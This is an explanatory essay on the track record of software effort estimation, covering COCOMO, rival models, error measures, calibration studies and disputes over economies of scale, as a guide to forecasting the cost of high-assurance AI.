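# Forecasting the cost of high-assurance AI from the track record of software effort estimation

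## What an effort estimate is and how its error is measured

Software effort estimation predicts how much human working time a software project will take. The prediction matters because someone has to approve a budget before the program is written, and people's time is usually the largest cost. *Software development cost estimation approaches* (Boehm, Abts and Chulani, 2000) traces serious research on the problem to a 1965 study of 169 projects, and the first robust formulas to the late 1970s. Many projects estimated since then are finished, so anyone with the records can compare the estimates with the actual effort.

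The track record of software effort estimation is relevant to forecasting the cost of high-assurance AI, meaning AI with strong, checkable evidence that it meets stated requirements. Few people have paid for such evidence yet, so there is no established price. Software projects, including the few that had to meet very strict standards, are the closest comparison with a long documented history. That history is easy to misread, mostly because the field uses several conflicting definitions of "accuracy".

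### From size to effort

Effort is working time, and estimators count it in person-months. The *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (Center for Software Engineering, University of Southern California, 2000), the handbook for a widely used estimation formula, defines a person-month as 152 hours, which leaves out holidays and weekends. Effort differs from calendar time. A job of 50 person-months, for example, might take a small team eleven months. Size is the amount of software to build, usually measured in thousands of source lines of code (KSLOC).

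A parametric model is a formula that links the two. Researchers fit it to finished projects, and most versions have this shape:

effort = a × size^b × multipliers

The constant *a* sets the general level of productivity. Each effort multiplier stands for one feature of the project, such as the skill of the programmers or the reliability the customer requires. It is 1.0 for an average project, higher if the feature adds work and lower if it saves work. The scale exponent *b* determines how effort grows with size.

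The COCOMO II manual has a worked example for an average project of 100 KSLOC, with *a* = 2.94, *b* = 1.15 and every multiplier at 1.0. Raising 100 to the power 1.15 gives about 199.5, and multiplying by 2.94 gives 587 person-months. If the customer needed unusual reliability and its multiplier were 1.2, the estimate would rise to 704 person-months. The table keeps *a* at 2.94 and all multipliers at 1.0, and changes only *b* and the size.

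| Scale exponent *b* | Effort at 100 KSLOC | Effort at 200 KSLOC | Effort at 1,000 KSLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 194 | 365 | 1,579 |
| 1.00 | 294 | 588 | 2,940 |
| 1.15 | 587 | 1,302 | 8,286 |

When *b* is 1, doubling the size of the software doubles the effort. When *b* is below 1, effort per line falls as the project grows, for instance because a fixed amount of start-up work is spread over more lines. When *b* is above 1, effort per line rises, which economists call a diseconomy of scale. The USC Center for Software Engineering attributes this to more people having to keep each other informed and more pieces having to fit together. Raising *b* from 0.91 to 1.15 multiplies the estimate by about three at 100 KSLOC and by about five at 1,000. Researchers still dispute which value the data from real projects support.

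### Five invented projects

In *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software*, Jørgensen lists four meanings that software people give to "effort estimate": the planned effort, the budgeted effort, the most likely effort, and the effort they have an even chance of not exceeding. These can differ widely for the same project, so it helps to know which one the estimator meant before measuring the error. Surveys of accuracy seldom establish this.

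Suppose that problem away, and take five invented projects with effort in person-months.

| Project | Estimate | Actual | Relative error | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 20% | +25% |
| B | 90 | 100 | 10% | +11% |
| C | 120 | 100 | 20% | −17% |
| D | 50 | 200 | 75% | +300% |
| E | 200 | 50 | 300% | −75% |

Relative error is the absolute difference between actual and estimated effort, divided by the actual effort. For project A, the difference is 20 and the actual effort is 100, so the relative error is 20%. The mean across all five projects is 85%.

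PRED(30) is the share of projects whose estimate fell within 30% of the actual figure. Three of the five projects (A, B and C) qualify, so PRED(30) is 60%. The measure does not reflect how far off the other two estimates were.

Overrun is actual cost divided by the cost forecast at approval, minus 1, adjusted for inflation. Here the estimate is also the approved budget, and every person-month costs the same. Project A overran by 25% although its relative error was 20%, because overrun divides by the forecast and relative error divides by the outcome. Project D cost four times its estimate, so its relative error was 75% and its overrun was 300%. The mean overrun is 49%.

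A company that ran all five projects would have budgeted 540 person-months and spent 550, finishing 2% over. The error across these projects can correctly be reported as 85%, 60%, 49% or 2%, depending on the measure.

### Why mean relative error is lopsided

Project D's estimate was too low and project E's too high, both by a factor of four, yet E's relative error is four times as large as D's. An estimate cannot go below zero, so the relative error of an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, while that of an overestimate has no limit. *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012) gives an example of two estimates that each miss by 90. An estimate of 100 for a project that took 10 has a relative error of 900%, while an estimate of 10 for a project that took 100 has a relative error of 90%.

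So an estimator can reduce mean relative error by guessing low, without estimating any better. Halving all five estimates in the table reduces it from 85% to 68.5%, but PRED(30) drops from 60% to zero and the company spends about twice its total budget.

This bias has probably distorted comparisons between estimation methods for years. In *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd tested it on simulated projects, patterned on real Finnish data, so that they knew the true relation between size and effort. They drew 1,000 samples of 40 projects each, and on each sample compared a regression formula of the correct form with a method that copies the effort of the most similar past projects. They tuned the copying method to whichever error measure they were using. The copying method had the lower mean relative error in 99.4%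 of samples. When they divided the error by the estimate instead of the actual effort, the regression had the lower error in 97.2%.

Most projects usually take close to some typical amount of effort, and a few take far more. In such a distribution, the most likely outcome is lower than the median, and the median is lower than the mean. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, show that if effort is roughly log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), mean relative error is a proper test only for estimates of the most likely effort. A funder who pays for many projects needs an estimate of the mean, which is about two and a half times the most likely outcome with the spread that Myrtveit and colleagues fitted to the Finnish projects.

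Average overrun has the opposite bias. An overrun cannot fall below −100% but can rise without limit, so a few large underestimates dominate the average, as project D does in the table. Summaries of large sets of overruns therefore need to show the whole distribution as well as the mean.

Shepperd and MacDonell's remedy is to compare a method's average absolute error, in person-months or hours, with the average absolute error from using the effort of a randomly chosen past project as the estimate. This is an easy test, but some methods fail it. On one set of 16 telecoms projects, both methods compared in an earlier study did worse than random guessing.

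Many researchers still hold that a good model should have a mean relative error of at most 20% and estimate at least 75% of projects to within 25% of the actual effort. Jørgensen checked the work they usually cite for these thresholds and found no evidence for them. Mean relative error and PRED are both still in use, for example in *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025).

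### Estimates made after the fact

When an estimate is made matters as much as how it is calculated. A forecast is the number someone commits to when a project is approved, before the program exists and while its size is still a guess. To make an after-the-fact estimate, a researcher takes a finished project, counts its lines of code, rates its other features with hindsight, and enters these into the formula. Most published accuracy figures for estimation models come from after-the-fact estimates, which make the models look better at forecasting than they are.

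Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested four models on fifteen finished projects and warned that his line counts, made after completion, were probably much more accurate than any count made beforehand. Shape of Code's *another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021) objects more strongly that researchers fit the formula to actual line counts, but users then enter estimated ones. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, observes that in practice the size usually comes from an expert's judgment, so the formula's output can reflect the expert's optimism.

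Bad early size estimates do less damage to effort estimates than one might fear, according to Mathew, Menzies and Hihn (2016) in *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation*. Early size estimates were off by at most 100% for all 50 US defence projects and for 13 of 14 NASA projects. They then took 265 finished projects in four data sets, randomly changed each true size by up to 100% in either direction, and measured the effort formula's error as a percentage of the error from random guessing. It rose from 3% to 8% in one data set, from 13% to 26% and from 14% to 27% in two others, and from 43% to 68% in the last. They call these increases minor because the formula's other inputs can change the estimate much more than size can.

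That is fair evidence that guessing size does not by itself make the method useless, but the error at least roughly doubled in three of the four data sets. The scrambled sizes were also centred on the true ones, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole organisation guesses low. The other inputs kept the values recorded for the real projects. If those inputs matter more than size, guessing them at approval adds error that the experiment left out.

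The choice of past projects can also introduce hindsight. The usual test removes one project from a data set, fits the model to all the rest, and predicts the missing one, so a project from 1985 may be estimated from projects that began in 1988. Sigweni, Shepperd and Turchi (2016), in *Realistic Assessment of Software Effort Estimation Models*, compared this with a test in time order, in which the model could use only projects already complete. The average error in the time-ordered test was 14% larger on a set of 77 Canadian projects and 48% larger on a set of 406 Finnish ones.

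Jørgensen's 2007 review reports that projects use on average 30–40% more effort than estimated, with no substantial improvement over the years. The true error may be larger, because a project can cut work to stay near its estimate. A supplier who quotes 1,000 hours and finds the job is much bigger can spend less on robustness and maintainability, and the estimate then looks more accurate than it was. A project that must give an outside examiner a fixed set of evidence has less room to cut work, so overruns in ordinary software may understate what to expect from high assurance.

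### What high assurance adds

Ordinary development ends when the software works well enough for its users. High assurance adds several kinds of work. Someone has to write down precisely what the system must do and must never do, which is often harder than it sounds. The team has to produce evidence that the system meets that specification, such as test records, analyses, documents that trace each requirement to the code, and perhaps proofs. People who did not build the system have to check the evidence. Whenever the software changes, the evidence goes out of date, so the team has to redo part of it for as long as the system stays in use.

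The strictest form of evidence is formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets its formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of the requirements. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might say that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. A proof covers every possible input, not just those tested. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, which checks every step. The result depends on the specification being right and on the assumptions under it being true, for example that the hardware behaves as its manual describes.

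Standard estimation formulas account for little of this. COCOMO II represents required reliability with a single multiplier, and its top rating is for software whose errors can endanger human life. The model's line count normally excludes undelivered supporting code, such as test drivers, unless the team builds it as carefully as the product. A proof is this kind of supporting material, and it can be far longer than the program it verifies.

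One meaning of "high-assurance AI" is assured software that an AI writes. An AI agent, which is a language model working in a loop with tools, produces a program and perhaps a proof, which a proof assistant checks. The product is still ordinary software, with lines to count and a specification to meet. The main new feature of its cost is that part of the bill is for tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and price a model's work.

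"High-assurance AI" can also mean assurance about a trained model itself, for example that it will not deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. A model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, not from code that someone wrote line by line, and there is no agreed mathematical statement of what "will not deceive" means. It is not even clear what would replace size in the formula. Assuring a model may well have a very different cost from assuring software that AI writes, and the record of software projects is much more relevant to the software. Even there, the record should be used with some caution, because parametric models rest on past experience and, as Boehm and colleagues put it, "their primary difficulty is with unprecedented situations".

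## COCOMO and its first outside test, 1981 to 1987

*Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) describes how early estimation formulas usually began with a guess about complexity. The estimator ranked a new program against past ones by complexity, looked up how many person-months per thousand instructions programs of that rank had taken, and multiplied by size. Nobody had an objective way to decide whether a program belonged at the 60th percentile or the 80th, and the choice changed the estimate by about a factor of two. Some organisations found that their most complex programs went faster because they assigned their best people to them.

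Barry Boehm, then at the aerospace and defence contractor TRW, replaced this one rating with fifteen. He published his Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, including all its constants, so anyone with project records could check it. Heemstra's 1992 survey, *Software cost estimation*, called it the best documented and most transparent model available.

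### Sixty numbers from 63 projects

Boehm worked from 63 finished projects and sorted software projects into three modes. Organic projects are fairly small and have a stable setting. Embedded projects are innovative, with tight constraints and changing requirements. Semi-detached projects fall between the two. Each mode has its own constant and scale exponent, shown here with the effort they predict when every multiplier is 1.0.

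| Mode | Constant *a* | Scale exponent *b* | Person-months at 10 KSLOC | Person-months at 200 KSLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 3.2 | 1.05 | 36 | 834 |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 40 | 1,133 |
| Embedded | 2.8 | 1.20 | 44 | 1,616 |

For a small program, going from organic to embedded adds about a quarter to the estimate. For a large one, it nearly doubles it.

Fifteen effort multipliers, which Boehm called cost drivers, then adjust the result. They cover the product (such as its complexity and required reliability), the computer, the people and the way the project works. The multiplier for programmers' ability runs from 1.42 for the weakest to 0.70 for the strongest, and the one for analysts runs from 1.46 to 0.71. For an organic project of 200 KSLOC, the estimate is 834 person-months with average staff, 415 with the strongest people in both roles and 1,729 with the weakest. The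 estimator has to supply these ratings, and few managers will rate their own team as weak.

In his book, Boehm reported the model's accuracy on its own projects. A basic version, which used only size and mode, came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29% of projects and within a factor of two for 60%. The version with multipliers was far more accurate, coming within 20% of the actual effort about 70% of the time, according to Boehm and Royce's *Ada COCOMO and the Ada Process Model*.

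That improvement is hard to interpret. The model has sixty parameters for 63 projects: 54 multiplier values other than 1.0, three constants and three exponents. Boehm set them partly by expert judgement rather than by regression alone, but a model with so much freedom should still look good on the projects that shaped it. Boehm and Royce report that Boehm fitted the model to 56 projects and checked it on seven later ones, but seven projects can barely distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 40% of the time.

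### Fifteen projects from a different business

Chris Kemerer, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested COCOMO and three rival models on a quite different kind of work. He presented his results in 1986 and published them in full in 1987. Miyazaki and Mori had reported an earlier outside test in *COCOMO Evaluation and Tailoring* (1985), but Kemerer's became the one that later researchers cited and reused.

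Kemerer's fifteen projects came from a national consulting firm that built data processing systems for businesses and non-profit organisations. The projects averaged about 200,000 lines, and most were in COBOL, the standard business programming language of the time. Kemerer gave the models the true sizes, measured each model's mean relative error and, separately, fitted a straight line from its estimates to the actual effort.

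COCOMO and SLIM both take lines of code as their input. SLIM is a commercial model by Lawrence Putnam, who started from an observation at IBM that the number of people on a project rises to a peak and then tails off along a regular curve. Rearranged to give effort, its central equation is:

effort = (size ÷ productivity constant)³ ÷ schedule⁴

Because of the fourth power, SLIM's estimate rises steeply as the schedule shortens. Cutting the schedule by 10% raises the estimate by 52%, and halving the schedule multiplies it by sixteen. In COCOMO, a tight schedule adds at most 23%. The cube also makes SLIM sensitive to the productivity constant. At a fixed schedule, setting the constant at half its true value multiplies the estimate by eight. A schedule 40% too short raises the estimate almost as much.

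The other two models do not use lines of code. Function Points, which Allan Albrecht developed at IBM, measures size by what the software does for its users. The estimator counts five kinds of item, such as inputs, outputs and internal files, and weights each by complexity. A simple input scores 3 and a complex internal file scores 15. The estimator then rates the whole system on 14 characteristics, which together can raise or lower the total by up to 35%. ESTIMACS, a commercial product by Howard Rubin, uses the answers to 25 questions about the software and the customer's organisation, but Heemstra found it unclear how the model turns them into an estimate.

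In the results below, the middle two variance figures come from *Case-Based Reasoning in Software Effort Estimation* (Vicinanza, Prietula and Mukhopadhyay, 1990), which repeated the straight-line fits on the same fifteen projects.

| Model | Mean relative error | Variance explained after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 772% | 88% |
| COCOMO | about 600% | 68% |
| Function Points | about 100% | 55% |
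| ESTIMACS | 85% | less than 55% |

An underestimate can have a relative error of at most 100%, so the averages for SLIM and COCOMO can come only from huge overestimates. Predicting zero effort for every project would have given an average error of 100%, far lower than SLIM's or COCOMO's and about the same as Function Points'. The last two models also tended to overestimate, though by much less, and Function Points underestimated the largest project by about a third.

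COCOMO's estimates were too high by a fairly steady factor. Vicinanza and colleagues fitted the line actual effort = 23 person-months + 0.15 × the estimate, so a COCOMO estimate of 1,000 person-months corresponded to about 170 actual person-months. The slope for Function Points was 0.96, so its estimates were about right overall and its errors were mostly scatter.

Variance explained is the share of the variation in actual effort that such a line accounts for, and for a refitted SLIM it was 88%. Kemerer's study gives strong evidence that the models got the level of effort badly wrong. It is also usually read as showing that they put projects in roughly the right order, but that reading needs some caution, because one of the fifteen projects took 1,107 person-months and the next largest took 336. That one project accounts for about four-fifths of all the variance, so a model could score well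 mainly by giving it a high estimate. The lines also had the advantage of being fitted to the projects on which Kemerer scored them. Kemerer concluded that the models improved on raw size but captured the causes of productivity poorly.

### Why the level was wrong

Kemerer thought Function Points and ESTIMACS did better because they came from business data processing, like his projects. Measuring size in lines of code probably made the mismatch between COCOMO and those projects worse. Before You Leap, a commercial package that Heemstra reviewed, converts one function point into 105 lines of COBOL but only 64 lines of LISP, so a COBOL program needs many lines to do a modest job. COCOMO would estimate the effort for all of them using a defence contractor's productivity. Even in organic mode, which gives its lowest estimates, COCOMO predicts 834 person-months for an average project of 200 KSLOC.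 Kemerer's projects took about 220 on average.

In an earlier experiment, Vicinanza and colleagues gave experienced software managers the COCOMO and Function Points inputs for ten of Kemerer's projects and asked for estimates. The best manager had a mean relative error of 32%, against 106% for Function Points and 758% for COCOMO, and worked by recalling similar past projects and adjusting for the differences. The sample is small, and the best of several experts will always look good. But the formulas were at least partly at fault, since an experienced manager could get much closer to the right level of effort from the same inputs.

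Experts do not always do so well. Heemstra describes a test in which 14 project leaders in the Netherlands estimated the effort for a finished project from a description written as if work had not yet begun. The project had taken eight person-months. The leaders' average estimate was 28 before they used any tool, and still 28 after they had seen the tools' estimates. Before You Leap, which feeds function points into COCOMO, also gave 28 on average, and ESTIMACS gave 49. The project was much smaller than those most models were based on, which may explain some of the tools' error but not the leaders'.

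Kemerer's error figures were at the high end for the period. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1999), in *An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques*, summarise a 1986 study in which Conte, Dunsmore and Shen ran SLIM, COCOMO and a third model on six data sets from very different settings. Mean relative errors were 70% to 90%. Conte and colleagues then built their own model and refitted it to each data set, which reduced the error to 21%. That figure measures the model's fit to projects already in the data, and fitting known projects is much easier than estimating a new one.

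### Calibration on projects the model had not seen

COCOMO's defenders had a reasonable reply. According to *Building tailor-made software cost model*, a guide to refitting the model, COCOMO is calibrated to a specific profile of projects and performs best on that profile. Boehm and Royce acknowledge that it did considerably worse on Kemerer's data, but say that on most carefully collected data it did about as well as on Boehm's own, in some cases only after recalibration. Kemerer also saw the need for recalibration and told organisations to collect records of their own projects for it. If the error comes mostly from a wrong constant, data from a handful of local projects should be enough to correct it.

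The US Air Force tested this idea more thoroughly than anyone else in this period. Ferens and Christensen, in the *Cost Estimation* issue of the defence software journal CrossTalk (2000), review ten master's theses from 1995 to 1997 that calibrated commercial and government models to military projects. The main database held records of more than 2,500 programs. The students divided them by type, such as avionics or ground systems, refitted a model to some of the projects in each group, and tested it on the rest. The table shows some of the results.

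| Model and type of project | Unseen projects | Mean relative error, before → after | Share within 25%, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVIC (Air Force version of COCOMO), military ground | 5 | 121% → 86% | 0% → 0% |
| SLIM, command and control | 3 | 62% → 67% | 0% → 0% |
| PRICE-S, military ground | 11 | 30% → 29% | 36% → 36% |
| SASET, military ground | 24 | 1,004% → 58% | 0% → 0% |
| SoftCost-OO, European ground support for space | 25 | 305% → 67% | 8% → 36% |

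Calibration helped, as its defenders had promised, when a model's estimates started out far off. It cut SASET's mean error from 1,004% to 58%, but none of the model's estimates for the 24 projects were within 25% of the actual figure, before or after. When a model's estimates were already at roughly the right level, calibration made little difference and sometimes increased the error. It raised the mean error of another model, SEER-SEM, from 154% to 210% on seven signal-processing projects.

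Ferens and Christensen cite an earlier thesis by Gerald Ourada, who calibrated REVIC on half of a set of 28 military ground projects. REVIC's estimates came within 30% of the actual effort for 57% of the projects in that half, but for only 28% of those in the other half. So a published accuracy figure based on the fitted projects may be about twice as high as the figure for new projects.

One thesis did report excellent results for CHECKPOINT, a commercial model based on function points. The model's mean errors were 4% to 16% on five groups of projects after calibration, and nearly as low without it. Another student then tested it on a different Air Force database, using a better method, and found errors of 37% to 205%. Ferens and Christensen could not fully account for the difference. Leaving CHECKPOINT's first result aside, they concluded that none of the models reliably came within 25%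 of the actual figure more than half the time. COCOMO's successor, COCOMO II, did no better. Bernheisel (1997), in *Calibration and Validation of the COCOMO II.1997.0 Cost/Schedule Estimating Model*, found a mean error of 33% on its best group after calibration, with 40% of projects within 25%. COCOMO II typically underestimated these military projects, whereas the 1981 model had overestimated Kemerer's business systems.

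The main Air Force database did not identify contractors, so a "local" calibration could mix firms with very different habits and ways of recording cost. This weakens the data as evidence against local calibration. But the second database did identify contractors, and calibrating a model called SAGE to a single contractor reduced the error in two cases (from 48% to 41% and from 32% to 21%) and increased it in a third (from 37% to 47%).

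Briand and colleagues studied 206 business projects from 26 Finnish companies, including 63 from one bank. They built one set of models from the bank's own projects and another from the other companies' projects, then tested both on bank projects not used to build them. The bank's own data gave no statistically significant advantage. The largest gap was for a method that copies the effort of the most similar past project. Its median error was 48% with the bank's data and 61% with the other companies'. Briand and colleagues considered the errors from all the models far from satisfactory.

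The Finnish companies wrote the same kind of software and counted its size the same way. COCOMO's source projects and Kemerer's differed in both respects, and this seems to matter more than whether the data come from one's own firm. Calibrating a formula is harder for high-assurance software because few organisations do that kind of work. A team would have to pool finished projects from several of them, and the records may not exist. Heemstra reports a survey of 598 Dutch organisations in which half of the respondents recorded no data on ongoing projects.

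## COCOMO II and whether large projects cost more per line

The 1981 version of COCOMO made the estimator assign each project to one of three modes, and for a large program that one choice could nearly double the estimate. In the 1990s Boehm, by then at the University of Southern California (USC), led a team that replaced the modes with a sliding scale. Their new model, COCOMO II, works out the scale exponent from five ratings:

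effort = 2.94 × size^E × multipliers

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

The exponent is the part of the model that matters most when forecasting the cost of a large project, and the hardest to check against data.

### Five ratings behind the exponent

In the COCOMO II manual from the USC Center for Software Engineering, the best rating on each scale factor scores zero, and worse ratings score higher.

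| Scale factor | What the estimator rates | Nominal score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness | How familiar this kind of product is to the organisation | 3.72 | 6.20 |
| Development flexibility | How strictly the software must conform to requirements set in advance | 3.04 | 5.07 |
| Architecture and risk resolution | How much of the design and the serious risk the team settles early | 4.24 | 7.07 |
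| Team cohesion | How well customers, users and developers work together | 3.29 | 5.48 |
| Process maturity | The organisation's level on a five-level scale of software management practice | 4.68 | 7.80 |

Precedentedness and flexibility depend mostly on the nature of the project, and they cover much of what distinguished the three modes of the original COCOMO. Managers can influence the other three scale factors.

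The nominal scores add up to 18.97, which gives an exponent of 1.10. The worst scores add up to 31.62 and give 1.226. With every multiplier at 1.0, the estimates in person-months are:

| Ratings | Exponent | 10 KSLOC | 100 KSLOC | 1,000 KSLOC | Effort for ten times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All best | 0.91 | 24 | 194 | 1,579 | 8.1 times |
| All nominal | 1.10 | 37 | 466 | 5,866 | 12.6 times |
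| All worst | 1.226 | 49 | 832 | 14,007 | 16.8 times |

The 100-KSLOC column agrees with the manual's examples of 194, 466 and 832 person-months. Moving one factor by one step changes the estimate at that size by only about 6%, so it takes several bad ratings to change it substantially.

The manual is less consistent about what an average project is. Its main worked example estimates 587 person-months using an exponent of 1.15 for "an average, large project", but the nominal ratings give an exponent of 1.10, which lowers the estimate by 21%. The example may be left over from the 1997 version of the model, whose nominal ratings do give 1.15. That version had a base exponent of 1.01, so even a project with perfect ratings had a slight diseconomy of scale. Three years later, the same research group had reduced the base to 0.91, which gave a well-run project an economy of scale.

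High-assurance work would score badly on flexibility because it must meet fixed requirements. A 100-KSLOC product that scores badly on flexibility, is unlike anything its builders have made before, and is average on the other three factors has an exponent of about 1.145, which raises the estimate from 466 to about 573 person-months. If a failure could kill someone, the reliability multiplier adds 26%. The top documentation rating, which applies when a project produces far more documents than the product's upkeep requires, adds another 23%. Together, these raise the estimate to about 890 person-months, 1.9 times that of an average project of the same size.

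### Expert opinion and 161 projects

COCOMO II has 24 main coefficients, one for each of the five scale factors and seventeen multipliers, plus two constants. The team calibrated them on 161 projects, or about seven per coefficient. The 1981 model had about one project per parameter.

An ordinary regression for the 1997 version of COCOMO II implied that software built for reuse in many products was cheaper to develop than software built for one. Boehm and colleagues found this hard to believe, and gave expert judgement 90% of the weight and the regression 10%.

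The 2000 version used a less arbitrary method, described in *Bayesian analysis of empirical software engineering cost models* (Chulani, Boehm and Steece, 1999). The method weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose experts put a coefficient at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the data put it at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The precisions are 100 and 25, so the experts get four-fifths of the weight and the combined value is 1.14. If more projects reduce the uncertainty in the data, the data get more weight.

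The new calibration fitted the projects much better. The table shows PRED(30) with one constant for all projects and then with the constant refitted to each organisation that supplied data.

| Version | One constant for all | Refitted to each organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 64% |
| 2000 | 75% | 80% |

These scores come from the projects that set the coefficients, so they are probably too high for new ones. After refitting, the 1997 version came within 25% of actual effort for 55% of its own projects, compared with 40% of the projects in Bernheisel's best military group. The 2000 version is probably also less accurate on new projects, although its use of expert judgement should make it overfit less than a pure regression.

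Newer estimation methods have not clearly done better. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that researchers kept comparing new methods with each other and not with decades-old ones. It made that comparison on four data sets with COCOMO-style ratings, and none of the newer methods, including elaborate ways of finding similar past projects, beat Boehm's original procedure. However, Boehm co-wrote the paper, and data recorded in COCOMO's own terms should suit COCOMO. The comparison also measured only relative performance, so even the best method's estimates could be far from the actual effort.

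The commercial tools in the Air Force theses were not reliably accurate either.

Users can refit COCOMO II to their own projects. PSM (1998), a software measurement programme, said in a conference presentation that parametric models are built on data that is "usually someone else's". The manual recommends using records of at least five local projects. For each project, the user computes the estimate without the constant and subtracts its natural logarithm from that of the actual effort. The constant is *e* raised to the average of these differences.

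This corrects the level of the estimates but not the exponent. A firm that calibrates on programs of about 20 KSLOC has good reason to trust its estimates near that size. But its estimate for a 500 KSLOC program also depends on the exponent, which its own records provide no check on.

### Why size might raise the cost per line

The usual argument for a diseconomy of scale is that the number of possible connections grows faster than the size of the project. A program of ten modules has 45 pairs of modules that might affect each other, and a program of twenty has 190. In the manual's example, a team that modifies two modules out of ten has to recheck each against the eight it left alone and the two against each other, which makes 17 interfaces out of 45. So changing 20% of the modules means rechecking 38% of the interfaces. The number of pairs of people on a team grows in the same way.

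Good structure weakens this effect a lot. If each module connects to only a few others, the number of interfaces grows roughly in proportion to the number of modules. Building custom tools can also be worthwhile on a large project, and those tools reduce the effort per line.

Most practitioners believe that large projects cost more per line. Steve McConnell, who wrote the programming handbook *Code Complete*, argues that programmers write code at about the same rate on large projects as on small ones, but that other activities take a larger share of the effort as projects grow. That is plausible, but Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, looked for good studies of whether management's share grows and found none.

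### Exponents from 0.66 to 1.49

Researchers have mostly tried to answer this question by fitting the exponent to data from finished projects. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a 2001 survey of twelve studies in which the exponent ranged from 0.66 to 1.49 and eight of the twelve were below 1. Across that range, writing ten times the code takes between 4.6 and 31 times the effort.

One response is that both sides are right. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, proposed that cost per line falls with size up to some most productive size and then rises, and found that this size varied widely between organisations. *Evidence on economies of scale in software development* (Banker, Chang and Kemerer, 1994) examined eleven data sets, partly with a method that does not assume a fixed formula, and found both economies and diseconomies of scale. If this is right,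 no single exponent describes how cost changes with size, and a formula fitted to smaller projects would underestimate the cost of one well beyond the most productive size.

The dispute continued. Kitchenham subtitled a 2002 review "why cannot researchers agree?", and Comstock, Jiang and Davies still saw no consensus when they later wrote *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*.

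### How the fit can go wrong

Jørgensen and Kitchenham think much of the problem comes from regressing effort on size. This method treats every size as exact and attributes all the scatter to effort. Errors in size flatten the fitted line, which lowers the estimated exponent. Leaving out projects because they took too little or too much effort also flattens the line.

Two invented sets of six projects, grouped in pairs, show both effects. In each set, the true relation is 5 person-months per KSLOC, so the true exponent is 1. In set 1, the effort is exact, but the recorded size is too low by a factor of 1.25 for one project in each pair and too high by the same factor for the other. In set 2, the sizes are exact, but one project in each pair took half the usual effort and the other took double.

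| True size (KSLOC) | Set 1: recorded sizes | Set 1: effort | Set 2: effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 and 62.5 | 250 each | 125 and 500 |
| 100 | 80 and 125 | 500 each | 250 and 1,000 |
| 200 | 160 and 250 | 1,000 each | 500 and 2,000 |

Fitting the usual formula to set 1 gives an exponent of 0.87, but the apparent economy of scale comes entirely from the miscounting.

Set 2 gives the correct exponent of 1.00 when all six projects are included. If the company keeps no records of jobs under 200 person-months, the 125-month project drops out and the exponent falls to 0.57. If the analyst then removes the 2,000-month project as an outlier, the exponent falls to zero, as if size had no effect on effort. Using only six projects exaggerates the effect of removing some, but Jørgensen and Kitchenham found the same pattern with 3,000 simulated projects whose true exponent was 1. Random errors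 of about 10% in both size and effort gave an estimated exponent of 0.80. Removing the quarter of projects with the least effort gave 0.55, and also removing the quarter with the most effort gave 0.32.

Companies do select projects this way. One data set that Kitchenham helped analyse left out changes that took less than 200 hours of staff time.

A simple way to check whether a fitted exponent is reliable is to fit the line the other way round, predicting size from effort, and convert the result back into an exponent. If the data lie exactly on a line, the two exponents agree. Otherwise, the ordinary exponent equals the reversed one multiplied by r², where r is the correlation between the logarithms of size and effort. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal spreads, which Jørgensen and Kitchenham consider fairly typical, the ordinary fit gives 0.80 and the reversed fit gives 1.25, so the same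 projects seem to show a strong economy of scale in the first fit and a strong diseconomy in the second.

They ran this test on ten data sets. The ordinary fit never gave a statistically significant diseconomy, and the reversed fit never gave a significant economy. The two fits agreed on only two sets, probably because those had too few projects for either fit to show a significant effect. The Shape of Code's *uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) reports the same inconsistency in another collection of projects and in Boehm's original 1981 data.

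Leaving factors out of the formula can also change the fitted exponent. In a set of Canadian projects, the exponent was 0.94 with size alone and 0.71 once Jørgensen and Kitchenham added project duration. Neither figure is obviously right, since both formulas leave out many other factors.

They make a strong case against inferring economies of scale from a fitted exponent, but measurement error probably explains less than their simulation suggests. The simulated sizes ran only from 100 to 200 units, and they acknowledge that a narrow range magnifies the effect of errors. Suppose instead that two-thirds of projects lie within a factor of 2.7 of the typical size, and that size counts have a spread of 28%, the figure they calculated from one study of people counting the same software. Their correction formula then implies that a true exponent of 1.10 would appear as about 1.04. Miscounting can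 therefore hide a diseconomy as mild as COCOMO II's nominal one, but it cannot by itself turn a steep diseconomy into an exponent of 0.8, so selection and missing factors would have to explain the remaining difference.

The reversed fit doesn't solve the problem either. On set 2 it gives an exponent of 2.5 because it treats real differences in productivity between projects as errors in size.

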